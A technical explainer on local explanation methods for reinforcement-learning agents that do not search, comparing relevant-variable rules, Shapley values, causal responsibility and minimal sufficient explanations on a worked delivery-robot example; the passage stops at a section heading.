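# Explaining single decisions of reinforcement-learning agents that do not search: relevant variables, reachable outcomes, reward decomposition and saliency maps

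## What it means to explain one action of an agent that does not search

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a rule that selects an action for each situation. The rule can work very well without it being clear why it selects one action over another, and when the rule is a large neural network, reading through its weights does not help. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to find the reasons for these choices.

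Part of that field explains single actions chosen by agents that do not look ahead when choosing. Since 2007 researchers have tried four main ways of explaining such an action: naming the state variable that matters most, naming the good or bad outcomes the action tends to lead to, splitting the expected reward into meaningful parts, and drawing saliency maps, which mark the inputs a network responds to. Baier and Kaisers objected in *Explainable Search* (2020) that such explanations are only snapshots of a policy.

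### States, rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either one action or probabilities for several actions.

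The agent's goal is to maximize the expected total reward over the whole run. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less unless γ = 1. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) points out an equivalent interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops at each step.

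Two quantities summarise the future. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′ that could come next. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, with each possible next state weighted by its probability. If the policy is optimal, V(s) equals the largest Q-value in s, and to act well the agent only has to pick the action with that Q-value. An agent with correct Q-values needs no model of how the world works, because the Q-values already include all the later consequences.

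Many problems have far too many states to list, so a factored MDP describes each state by the values of several named variables. Twenty yes/no variables are enough to describe more than a million states. The names also make explanations easier to follow, because a reader can understand "battery low" more readily than "state 417,203". Khan and colleagues assume that variable names are meaningful. But someone has to choose the variables, and the explanations depend on that choice. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) explain a decision by changing the state variables one step at a time. They warn that the output becomes harder to interpret when the variables are something like raw pixels.

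### Agents that search and agents that do not

At each step, a searching agent simulates what could follow each available action from its current state, often many steps ahead, and picks the action whose simulated futures look best. A non-searching agent gets Q-values from a table or a network, or passes the state through a policy network, and acts on the result.

*A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) calls the first procedure decision-time planning, a computation whose output is one action for the current state. Background planning instead uses simulated experience to improve a stored value estimate, usually long before the agent meets the state in question. An agent trained by background planning still counts as non-searching because it simulates nothing when it chooses an action. An agent that stores only V and has a model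 of the world is a borderline case, because it must compare the predicted next states before it can pick an action, which is already the shallowest possible search.

The distinction matters because a search produces a tree of possible futures with the agent's estimates attached, and an explanation can draw on that tree. Baier and Kaisers concede that such trees are hard to read, even for the people who design the algorithms. A non-searching agent produces no such tree, and according to Sequeira and colleagues (2019), whom Baier and Kaisers quote, the "why" behind a decision gets lost during learning, while the policy converges. At most, an explanation can still draw on the fact that one action has a higher value than another.

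The line between agents that search and agents that do not is less clear for neural networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined DRC, an agent with no built-in model of its world, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They looked for concepts useful for planning in the network's internal representations, then traced how plans formed there. When they intervened on those representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They concluded that the agent had learned to plan, using something that strongly resembles a search run from both ends of the problem at once. So an agent built without search can still do something like it internally. This evidence covers one kind of agent in one puzzle, and they needed purpose-built probes to recover the plan. The four techniques all predate this finding, and none of them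 relies on an internal plan.

### One decision, and two questions about it

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state. A global explanation accounts for the whole policy, for instance by training a small decision tree to imitate it or by showing examples of typical behaviour. A global explanation can miss what a person wants to know. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess tutor that describes how it plays in general when a student is puzzled by a recommended move. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) also note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even a small tree that imitates the policy closely explains the imitation rather than the policy itself.

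Elashkin and Grumberg make a practical case for local explanations. An agent that performs well on average can make one sudden, catastrophic error, such as a taxi agent steering into a wall. Average reward does not show the cause, and a policy summary may well leave out the state where the error happened.

Explaining an action is also harder than explaining a classifier's output. An image classifier is done once it has labelled a picture "cat", but an action is worth taking or avoiding mainly because of what comes later, including the agent's own later actions. Baier, Keane and colleagues repeated this point in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), noting that a method borrowed from classification may show which features influenced an action but will not explain how the action contributes to the long-term objective.

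Published taxonomies differ on whether to group local explanations of non-searching agents together. Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the learning problem they draw on, so saliency maps fall under "feature importance" and reward decomposition under "learning process and MDP", although both can explain a single choice. Baier and Kaisers put the four kinds covered in this report in one group, along with a fifth method that learns to translate an agent's decisions into the kind of explanation people gave for their own behaviour in the same task. Milani and colleagues caution that such rationalisations can be plausible without being valid, and may raise a user's trust without being based on how the agent decided. This is a strong reason to keep the fifth method separate from the other four, which at least start from the agent's own values, network or decision problem.

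A person can ask why an agent chose an action, or why it chose that action rather than a particular alternative. Answering the first question requires giving the reasons for the action, while answering the second requires only a difference between the two actions. Elashkin and Grumberg cite research suggesting that people find answers of the second kind, called contrastive, easier to understand. The first question can also involve many alternatives. Khan and colleagues built a course-advising system that chooses among 21 pairs of electives, so a full answer to "why this pair?" has to compare it with the other 20.

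"Why not another action?" can be read in two ways. One compares the two actions in the same state. The other, used by Elashkin and Grumberg, keeps the policy fixed and looks for the smallest change to the state that would make the agent act differently. They tried this on a standard test problem in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location and the trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. Only changes to the passenger's destination left this choice the same. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another stop, was enough to change it. This kind of answer identifies exactly the smallest changes that would alter the decision, but it doesn't explain the benefit of picking the passenger up.

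### The delivery robot

An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, lets us compare the techniques on equal terms. A robot has to deliver a parcel. Three variables describe its situation: the battery is low or high, the corridor is clear or blocked, and a light is on or off. The light affects nothing and is included as a test, since a sound explanation should never mention it. The three variables give eight working states, in addition to the states "delivered", "stranded" and "idle".

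The robot has two actions, deliver and recharge. Deliver takes it to "delivered" or "stranded" at the next step, and the chance of stranding depends on the battery and the corridor. Recharge gives a reward of −1 and fills the battery, but does not change the corridor or the light. The reward is +10 in "delivered" and −20 in "stranded". From either state, the robot moves to "idle", where it stays and receives no reward. The run lasts three time steps, and rewards are not discounted.

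If p is the chance of stranding, the Q-value of Deliver at the first step is (1 − p) · 10 + p · (−20) = 10 − 30p. The Q-value of Recharge is −1 plus the value of the same state with a full battery. In that state the best action is Deliver, worth 10 if the corridor is clear and 7 if it is blocked, so Recharge is worth 9 or 6 respectively, regardless of the initial battery level.

| Battery | Corridor | Chance of stranding after Deliver | Q(Deliver) | Q(Recharge) | Action chosen |
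|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clear | 0 | 10 | 9 | Deliver |
| High | Blocked | 0.1 | 7 | 6 | Deliver |
| Low | Clear | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | Recharge |
| Low | Blocked | 0.5 | −5 | 6 | Recharge |

Each row holds whether the light is on or off. The corridor changes every Q-value in the table, but the agent's choice depends only on the battery.

The best action also depends on the time left. Three steps are just enough to recharge, deliver and collect the +10. With only two steps left, recharging would reduce the reward by 1 and leave no time to collect the +10, so a robot with a low battery and a clear corridor would risk delivering. The table and everything computed from it apply only to the first step.

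The decision to explain is the robot's choice of Recharge when the battery is low, the corridor is clear and the light is on. In this state, Recharge has a Q-value of 9 and Deliver has a Q-value of 4. The explanation "It has the highest Q-value" is true but uninformative, because the robot always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. It also leaves out what contributes to each value.

The Q-values in the table don't show the outcomes behind them. The value 9 appears twice in the Recharge column, once for a low battery, where recharging removes a one-in-five risk of stranding, and once for a full battery, where it achieves nothing. A guaranteed reward of 4 would also have the same Q-value as the robot's actual gamble between +10 and −20. A searching robot would have built both branches before acting and could display them, while the non-searching robot has only the two Q-values.

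For Khan and colleagues, explaining a decision therefore means explaining why the chosen action has the highest expected utility, so an explanation has to account for the Q-value. They see two reasons why this is hard for people to follow. People have poor intuitions about the probability of an event several steps ahead, and rewards mostly express a preference among states rather than a tangible quantity such as money or time. The robot's rewards of +10 and −20, for example, rank a delivered parcel above a stranded robot but have no unit.

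## From 2007: naming the state variable that matters most

The earliest of the four techniques explains an action by naming one state variable, without giving the numbers. It came out of a project to train power-plant operators.

### A training assistant for power-plant operators

In an emergency, a plant operator has to quickly take in a lot of information, find the source of the problem and correct it. Emergencies are also rare, so even experienced operators can forget how to handle them. *An MDP Approach for Explanation Generation* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that trains operators for emergencies. The assistant uses an MDP of the plant that a planning program has already solved, so it has a recommended action for every situation and does not need to search. When a trainee takes a different action, the assistant explains the recommended one.

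The training exercise was about the drum, a water tank in the plant's steam system. Under some conditions the drum's water level becomes unstable, and the trainee has to use the control valves to bring it back to a safe state. Four variables describe the situation: drum pressure, main steam flow, feed-water flow and power generation.

At first, an expert wrote the explanations by hand. Each gave the recommended action, a reason in words, and a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted. In one example, the action was to close the feed-water valve and the highlighted variable was generation, because the plant was generating no power.

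In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues report a test of these explanations on 10 people with different levels of experience. Everyone practised on a simulator with the assistant, which suggested actions and pointed out errors, but only one of two groups also received the expert's explanations. Both groups then faced similar emergencies without the assistant. The group that had received explanations needed significantly fewer attempts to reach the goal without errors. The sample was small, though. The study also tested complete explanations written by a human, so the results don't show whether the highlighted variable was the part that helped.

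Writing explanations by hand took the expert a lot of time, so the team wanted to automate it. They noticed that all the expert's explanations started from a relevant variable, the one that mattered most in the situation. The program therefore had to find that variable first. It then used the variable and the recommended action to look up text in a knowledge base about the plant's valves, components and procedures, and put this text into a template, with more detail for novices than for advanced operators. The MDP supplies only the action and the variable, so the reasons given in the explanation come from text that people had already written about the plant.

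### Two rules for finding the relevant variable

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, proposed two rules. Let N_X(s) stand for the states that differ from the current state s only in the value of the variable X. The utility rule scores X by the largest change in value that altering X can produce:

rel_V(X, s) = max |V(s′) − V(s)|, over all s′ in N_X(s)

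The policy rule counts how many of the alterations change the optimal action π*:

rel_A(X, s) = the number of states s′ in N_X(s) for which π*(s′) ≠ π*(s)

Under either rule, the variable with the highest score is the relevant one. Both rules need little computation, because they only require looking up values or actions from the already solved MDP. With twenty yes/no variables, a program checks only twenty neighbouring states.

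The team also used a slightly different utility rule, which takes the difference between the highest and lowest V that X can produce while the other variables stay fixed. For a yes/no variable, the two rules give the same result. But if X has three possible values that make V 0, 5 or 10, and V is now 5, the largest change from the current state is 5, while the full range is 10.

In an early test, they applied this version first and used the policy rule to break ties. The procedure picked the same variable as the expert in all 10 cases. They later compared the rules with the expert's choices in a representative sample of 30 plant states and reported strong general agreement. They preferred the utility rule, at least for the power plant, because its results were more specific and very accurate. The policy rule's scores are whole numbers and often small, so ties are likely. If no single alteration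 changes the action, every variable scores zero.

These comparisons show that the rules find the variable an expert would point to, which is useful for a training program whose explanations are meant to sound like the expert's. They are weaker evidence about why a policy selects an action, because the expert was explaining why someone should act that way in the plant, and a policy could depend on something the expert would never mention.

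### The rules disagree about the delivery robot

The robot's battery is low, the corridor is clear and the light is on. The robot chooses Recharge, and V is 9. Each row below changes only one of these variables.

| Alteration | New V | Change in V | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery becomes high | 10 | 1 | Deliver |
| Corridor becomes blocked | 6 | 3 | Recharge |
| Light goes off | 9 | 0 | Recharge |

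The utility rule picks the corridor, and the policy rule picks the battery because only the battery changes the action. Both rules correctly score the light zero.

The disagreement also occurs in other states. At the first step, a low battery always lowers V by 1 and a blocked corridor always lowers it by 3, so the utility rule picks the corridor in all eight working states, whether the robot delivers or recharges. Answering "why are you recharging?" with "because of the corridor" would be misleading, because a clear corridor is a reason to deliver. Blocking it would increase Recharge's advantage over Deliver from 5 to 11.

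The utility rule picks the variable that has the most influence on how well things will go from here, which a trainee operator may well need to know. In a power plant, the recommended action will often be an attempt to correct the variable that is causing the most trouble, and then the utility rule and the policy rule pick the same variable. For the robot they pick different ones, because recharging does nothing about the corridor. We need the policy rule to find out what would have made the agent act differently.

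Both rules can only pick from the variables that someone has listed. Suppose the robot's designer had included the number of steps left as a fourth variable, with the values three, two and one. With two steps left the robot would deliver, and V would be 4. With one step left it would also choose Deliver, since recharging costs 1 and no reward can arrive in time, and V would be 0. The time left would then score 9 under the utility rule and 2 under the policy rule, beating the corridor and the battery. (Part of this is an artefact, because the policy rule's count favours variables with many possible values.)

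Real plants have the same problem. In *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*, Reyes, Spaan and Sucar consider a generator that suddenly loses some or all of its electrical load. The ordinary controls can then no longer stabilise the water level in the drum, and the assistant can't observe the loss directly. They propose adding a variable for the loss, which the assistant would infer from the other readings. Without this variable, neither rule could identify the loss of load as the reason for an action.

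### What a single change can miss

Even with the right variables, changing them one at a time can miss reasons that involve two variables together. This can happen at the delivery robot's second step, when it is too late to recharge and still collect the +10. Recharge is then worth −1 in every working state, while Deliver keeps its four values. Only the lowest of these, −5, is below −1, so the robot recharges only if the battery is low and the corridor is blocked.

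Now suppose the battery is high and the corridor is clear, so the robot delivers. It would still deliver if the battery were low or the corridor were blocked, but not if both were true. The policy rule gives every variable a score of zero, although the battery and the corridor together completely determine the action. The utility rule picks the battery, with a change of 6 against 3 for the corridor, but it doesn't show that both would have to change for the robot to act differently.

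Later researchers have dealt with such cases by averaging over many combinations of variables, analysing causes formally, or looking for sets of facts that guarantee the action.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. No party can win a vote alone, but any two can win together. If the parties join a coalition in random order, each is equally likely to be the one that gives it a majority. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 1/3, although seat numbers alone would suggest that the small party has hardly any power.

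To explain an agent, we treat the state variables as the players. Let F be the set of all n variables and let v(C) be the quantity of interest when only the variables in the subset C are known. The Shapley value of variable i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets C that leave out i, and |C| is the number of variables in C. The last bracket is the difference that learning i makes once C is known. The factor in front weights these differences so that φ_i is their average over every order in which we could learn the variables.

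Shapley proved in 1953 that this formula is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between knowing every variable and knowing none. Two variables that always make the same difference must get equal shares, and a variable that never makes a difference must get zero. If we form a weighted sum of two games, each variable's share must be the same weighted sum of its shares in the two games.

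We can use the formula to explain the advantage of Recharge over Deliver at the robot's first step, Q(Recharge) − Q(Deliver), which is 5 in the state we want to explain. For unknown variables, we take an unweighted average over the eight working states.

| What is known | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 |
| Battery is low | 8 |
| Corridor is clear | 2 |
| Battery is low and corridor is clear | 5 |

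If we learn about the battery first, the gap rises by 4.5, from 3.5 to 8. If we already know that the corridor is clear, it rises by 3, from 2 to 5. The battery's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, +3.75. The corridor lowers the gap by 1.5 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its value is −2.25. The light's value is 0. The three values sum to 1.5, which is the actual gap of 5 minus the average gap of 3.5.

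Unlike either of the earlier rules, the signs show that the low battery counts in favour of recharging and the clear corridor counts against it. If we had altered the variables one at a time and measured the size of the change in the gap, the two would have tied, since altering the battery moves the gap from 5 to −1 and altering the corridor moves it from 5 to 11.

Shapley values also handle the second-step case, where the policy rule fails. With nothing known, the chance that the robot delivers is 3/4. Learning either that the battery is high or that the corridor is clear raises it to 1, and learning the other fact then adds nothing, so each variable gets +1/8. The equal shares show that both variables matter, but not that either fact alone would have been enough.

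### Explaining behaviour, prediction or performance

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to agents without working out what the results meant. Some had run standard Shapley software on the policy, and others on the value function. The two methods explain different things, and neither shows how much a variable contributes to the agent's performance.

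Explaining behaviour means dividing the probability that the agent selects a particular action among the state variables, and explaining a prediction means dividing the value estimate V or Q among them. To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues hide some variables from the agent in the state being explained and ask how much reward it would then actually collect. In that state, the agent selects its action with probabilities averaged over the states that match what it can still observe, and it follows its normal policy everywhere else.

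For the robot at the first step, again with a plain average over the working states, the results are:

| Quantity explained | All variables known | None known | Battery | Corridor | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of Recharge | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: V | 9 | 8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Performance: expected reward | 9 | 6.5 | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that can't observe its battery would recharge half the time, for an expected reward of (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. Observing the battery would raise that by 2.5, and observing the corridor would add nothing. The corridor has the largest share only in the prediction row, which matches the utility rule's answer. Its −2.25 share of the gap reflects its effect on how strongly the robot prefers to recharge, but at this step it never changes what the robot does.

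A small grid example from Beechey and colleagues shows this difference clearly. The best move is north in every square, so the agent gains nothing from observing its position. But squares closer to the goal have higher Q-values, and Shapley values computed from Q give the vertical coordinate a contribution of −0.5 in one of the starting squares, while its contribution to performance is correctly zero.

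The opposite mistake occurs in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so V is 0 in every position. Shapley values for V are therefore zero for every square, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. Shapley values for performance do credit the squares that reveal the threat.

A variable can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting its performance. For example, a vehicle might turn left at a junction only if it observes a road sign, even though both turns lead to the destination by equally short routes. The sign then gets a large share of the credit for the left turn but none for the vehicle's performance.

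In larger problems, the values showed things that were harder to guess. Beechey and colleagues tried a small version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, one opened square contributed far more to performance than any other because it was the only one that could reveal the exact location of the second mine. In the taxi problem, observing the destination made performance worse in a state where the taxi had not yet collected its passenger. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive to the destination too early.

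These results are sensible, but Beechey and colleagues judged them mostly against their own understanding of the games. They also warn that people tend to read too much into Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much a variable contributed, but any explanation of why it contributed is a hypothesis that needs a separate test, as with the Minesweeper square.

### Filling in the unknown variables

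All Shapley values depend on what we assume about the variables the agent can't observe. The plain average for the robot treats every combination as equally likely. Beechey and colleagues (2025) instead weight each state by how often the policy visits it, given the known variables, so the average includes only situations the agent encounters.

But it can also give credit to variables that the agent ignores. In one example, a vehicle passes two junctions and follows the arrows on the road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle ignores the distances, but distance and direction each get a contribution of 0.25 to the turn, because an observer could work out the turn from either.

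The robot's light would have the same effect if it came on exactly when the battery was low. The method would then give the light half the credit for Recharge, and so fail the test the light was included for.

The alternative is to draw the unknown values without regard to the known ones. A variable that the policy never uses then gets zero. But this also creates states that can't occur, such as a low battery with the light off, and a network's output for such a state may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the weighted version for this reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so irrelevant variables are rare in practice.

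If the light and the battery always change together, the weighted version gives the same answer whether the policy relies on the battery or on the light. An engineer checking the policy for mistakes has to try combinations that don't normally occur to find out which one it uses.

Computing time is another obstacle. With n variables there are 2^n subsets, and each one needs an average over the states. Twenty yes/no variables have more than a million subsets, whereas Elizalde and colleagues' rules use only twenty neighbouring states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. One network takes states with some of the variables masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Because many states look alike when masked, its best prediction is the average of their probabilities,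 which is the v(C) that the formula needs. Another network learns to output the Shapley values, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that a flexible enough network, trained to the best possible solution, gives the exact Shapley values for states that the policy visits. Real training isn't guaranteed to reach that solution, so an odd-looking explanation might come from the agent's policy or from an error in the network that explains it. Shapley values also become hard to interpret when there are thousands of inputs, as with the images for which other researchers developed saliency maps.

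### Looking for causes

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, object that Elizalde and colleagues' rules use "what if?" reasoning without a formal analysis of causes. The altered state may be one the agent could never reach from its current state. They also criticise Shapley-based methods for giving each input a separate value and not capturing the effect of changing several at once.

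Their own method uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each one depends on others. They write the computation of an MDP's optimal policy as such a model and then look for the variables whose current values caused the action. The MeanRESP algorithm measures each variable's responsibility for the action. It works with several definitions of cause and responsibility, and it can approximate when an exact answer would take too long.

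A common definition of responsibility shows how this helps with the robot's second step. A variable has responsibility 1/(k + 1) if changing it affects the outcome only after we change k other variables. When the battery is high and the corridor is clear, changing the battery level affects the action only after we block the corridor, so k is 1 and the battery's responsibility is 1/2. The corridor's responsibility is also 1/2, and the light's is 0.

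Rewards and transition probabilities can also be causes, so the same action can have several kinds of explanation. At the robot's first step, for example, we could say that it recharges because its battery is low. We could also cite the 0.2 chance of stranding if it delivers now, since it would deliver if that chance were below 1/30. Or we could cite the low penalty for recharging, which would have to rise from 1 to more than 6 before the robot chose a different action.

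Nashed and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, people significantly preferred the causal explanations to those from existing heuristic methods. The other tested whether people's preferences among explanations depend on how much control they have over a self-driving car. But preferring an explanation doesn't show that people understood the agent better. The method also needs an explicit MDP to identify causes other than the inputs. A trained policy network doesn't contain explicit rewards or transition probabilities, so MeanRESP can explain its decisions only in terms of its inputs.

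### Facts that guarantee the action

Another way to explain a decision is to find facts about the state that are enough to determine the agent's choice, rather than to score variables. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux's *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* defines an explanation as a set of facts such that the policy selects the same action in every state where they all hold. The set is minimal if removing any fact would break this guarantee.

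To find a minimal set of facts for one decision, a program starts with the complete state and tries to drop each fact in turn. It translates the neural network into mathematical constraints and has a solver search for a state that matches the remaining facts but leads to a different action. If the solver finds one, the program puts the fact back; otherwise it leaves the fact out. This method comes from earlier work on classifiers, and Selvey and colleagues extended it to whole sequences of actions in problems without chance. They check the actions one at a time, so the number of solver calls is at most the number of actions multiplied by the number of variables. Checking the whole sequence at once proved impractical except for short sequences.

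For the robot's first decision, the program can drop the light and the corridor, because a robot with a low battery recharges whatever their values are. It can't drop the battery, so the explanation is just "battery low". At the second step, the battery is high and the corridor is clear, and either fact alone guarantees Deliver. There are therefore two minimal explanations, and which one the program returns depends on which fact it tries to drop first.

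Selvey and colleagues give a similar example with a traveller who needs either a pass or cash for a toll road. If she has both, each is a sufficient reason to drive straight to the toll gate. Their example also shows how a minimal set can expose an odd policy. Suppose the traveller has neither, and the policy sends her to a cash machine. If the explanation includes "it is sunny", the policy would have acted differently in some other weather, and a person can ask whether the weather should affect the decision.

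The guarantee covers every combination of values in the model, including any that never occur in reality, so a network that behaves strangely in an impossible state could make an extra fact necessary in the explanation. The guarantee also does little to explain why the action makes sense. "Battery low" is enough to determine the robot's choice, but someone who doesn't know that a robot can get stranded on the way wouldn't learn what recharging is for. Khan and colleagues found one variable at one time step too little, and looked for a set of statements that together completely justify the action.

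## From 2008: naming the outcomes an action tends to reach

Khan, Poupart and Black worked at the University of Waterloo on the course-advising program, which recommends two electives for the coming term. A student has three terms left in which to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. The team wanted explanations that show what a choice is likely to lead to several terms ahead.

Khan, Poupart and Black first tried to explain such decisions in 2008, in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*. They wrote sentence templates about "preferred scenarios", which are sets of states with a high reward, and a program filled in the blanks. For a student who had taken no electives yet, one resulting explanation was that the courses cs343 and cs448 gave the highest chance, 73.51%, of meeting both degree requirements.

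The program had too many true sentences to choose from. Six templates fitted this student's situation, and more than 450 did once the team added scenarios from a hand-written knowledge base. A true sentence also didn't prove that the chosen action was best, because an inferior action can offer the best chance of one particular good outcome. The program had no test for whether the sentences it showed were enough to justify the choice.

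### Adding up rewards by outcome

We usually calculate a policy's value by adding up the rewards in the order in which they arrive. We get the same total if we work out how often the policy will visit each state and multiply by the reward there. The expected number of visits is the state's occupancy frequency, λ. Khan and colleagues calculate it from

λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · λ(s)

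Here s₀ is the current state, δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is that state and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all states s. The δ counts the visit that the agent is making now, and the sum counts later arrivals. The value is then

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · R(s, π(s))

To get another action's Q-value, we count the visits again with that action as the first step. If the delivery robot delivers at once with a low battery and a clear corridor, we expect 0.8 visits to "delivered" and 0.2 visits to "stranded". The Q-value is 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 20 = 4, as before. An occupancy frequency can exceed 1 if the agent returns to a state or stays there, so it isn't a probability.

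Course advising has 117.4 million states, so a sum with one term per state would be too long to be useful to a reader. The only rewards are one for passing six electives and another for covering three areas. Khan and colleagues treat these as two reward variables with two values each. They group all the states that give the same value of a reward variable into a scenario and add up the frequencies of those states. The sum then has one term for each value of each reward variable, which makes four terms for course advising.

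Each term can become a sentence that names the action, the scenario and the expected number of visits. If the chosen action's frequency is at least twice the next highest, the sentence adds that this is the only action likely to lead there so often. If its frequency is the highest by a smaller margin, the sentence describes it as "as high as any other action". Matching versions cover the lowest frequency. If the action is neither highest nor lowest, the sentence gives only the number. The rewards never appear, because the team thought readers would find numerical utilities hard to grasp.

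### When the sentences are enough

Khan and colleagues call a set of sentences sufficient if it proves on its own that the action is optimal, and minimal if no smaller set is sufficient. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSE, has both properties. Khan and colleagues expected sufficiency to matter most to designers debugging a model, and minimality to users who want to read as little as possible.

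To test for sufficiency, suppose that we state only the terms in a set E. For every other term, we assume the worst reward that its reward variable can give, r_min. The explanation then guarantees a value of

V_E = Σ λ_i · r_i (for terms i in E) + Σ λ_j · r_min,j (for terms j not in E)

The explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than the Q-value of every other action. Assuming the worst for the missing terms matters when rewards can be negative, because counting those terms as zero could hide a loss. When all rewards are positive, counting them as zero would be too pessimistic and would add unnecessary sentences to the explanation.

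Stating a term raises the guaranteed value by λ_i · (r_i − r_min,i). Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, call this the gain. Gains are never negative and they simply add up, so taking the largest ones first always produces the smallest sufficient set. The full algorithm has five steps:

1. For each value of each reward variable, find the scenario that earns it.
2. For each action, calculate the occupancy frequency of every scenario.
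3. For each scenario, calculate what its term contributes if we state it and what it contributes if we leave it out.
4. Sort the terms by gain and add them from the top until the guaranteed value beats every other action's Q-value.
5. Turn the selected terms into sentences.

The second step takes almost all the computation, and in the worst case this grows with the cube of the number of states. The team used a compact representation that merges states with identical values. With the optimal policy and the second-best action already calculated, generating an explanation for course advising took about 1 second on an ordinary laptop.

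In a numerical example from *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010), each degree requirement is worth 100. The best pair of courses completes the six electives with a frequency of 0.67 and covers the three areas with a frequency of 0.95, so its value is 162. The second-best pair has frequencies of 0.25 and 0.68, so its value is 93. Covering the areas is enough to guarantee the best pair a value of 95, which is already more than 93, so the explanation consists only of the sentence about areas.

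This is a valid proof, but it's an odd answer to give a student. The two pairs differ by 42 points on completing the electives and by only 27 on covering the areas. The program selects the areas because they contribute most to the chosen action's value, and how the rival does on each term plays no part in the selection. (The later MSX, a smallest set of reward types, starts from the differences between two actions instead.)

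Readers also can't check the proof from these sentences, because the program shows neither the rewards nor the rival action's Q-value. They have to trust that the program has compared 95 with 93.

### The robot's reasons for recharging

The delivery robot has a low battery, a clear corridor and three steps to go. We can give it two reward variables, one for the outcome and one for the penalty for recharging. The gains below are for the chosen action, Recharge.

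| Scenario | Reward | Visits after Recharge | Visits after Deliver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | +10 | 1 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Stranded | −20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither delivered nor stranded | 0 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Recharging | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not recharging | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If we state no terms, we have to assume three steps at −20 and three at −1, so the guaranteed value is −63. Stating "neither delivered nor stranded", the term with the largest gain, raises it to −23. Adding "delivered" raises it to 7, above Deliver's Q-value of 4, so these two terms are sufficient. In the team's wording, Recharge is likely to lead to "neither delivered nor stranded" about 2 times and to "delivered" about 1 time, each "as high as any other action".

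The explanation leaves out the light, so it passes that test, but it also leaves out the battery, because no reward depends directly on the battery. It describes what recharging leads to, so a reader who wants to know which features of the present state make recharging worthwhile still needs something like the policy rule.

More seriously, there is no sentence about getting stranded, although avoiding that risk is the largest advantage of Recharge. Recharge is 5 points better than Deliver. Avoiding the risk of stranding adds 4 points, a more certain delivery adds 2, and recharging takes away 1. The sentence with the largest gain is equally true of both actions, since the robot spends two steps neither delivered nor stranded whichever it chooses.

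Stranding is missing because the robot never gets stranded after recharging, so the term contributes nothing to Recharge's value. Khan and colleagues considered a related case, in which an action is optimal because it alone avoids a dead end. They argued that the MSE conveys this implicitly, because the dead end would have a low reward and the optimal action would rarely lead to it. This is only partly true for the robot. The two stated frequencies add up to 3, so a reader who knows that the run lasts three steps can infer that the robot spends none of them stranded. But the reader cannot learn from the explanation that delivering now would carry a one-in-five risk of stranding.

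The problem doesn't go away when the chosen action carries a risk of its own. The gain formula subtracts r_min, so the worst value of a reward variable always has a gain of zero, however often it occurs. Suppose that the battery is high and the corridor is blocked. The robot delivers, with a 0.1 chance of getting stranded, and the MSE needs three terms:

- neither delivered nor stranded, 2 visits
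- delivered, 0.9 visits
- not recharging, 3 visits

Recharging first would give the same numbers for "neither" and "delivered", so the two actions differ only in the last term. The explanation still leaves out the 0.1 chance of getting stranded, which this method can never include.

### What stays the same when the rewards change

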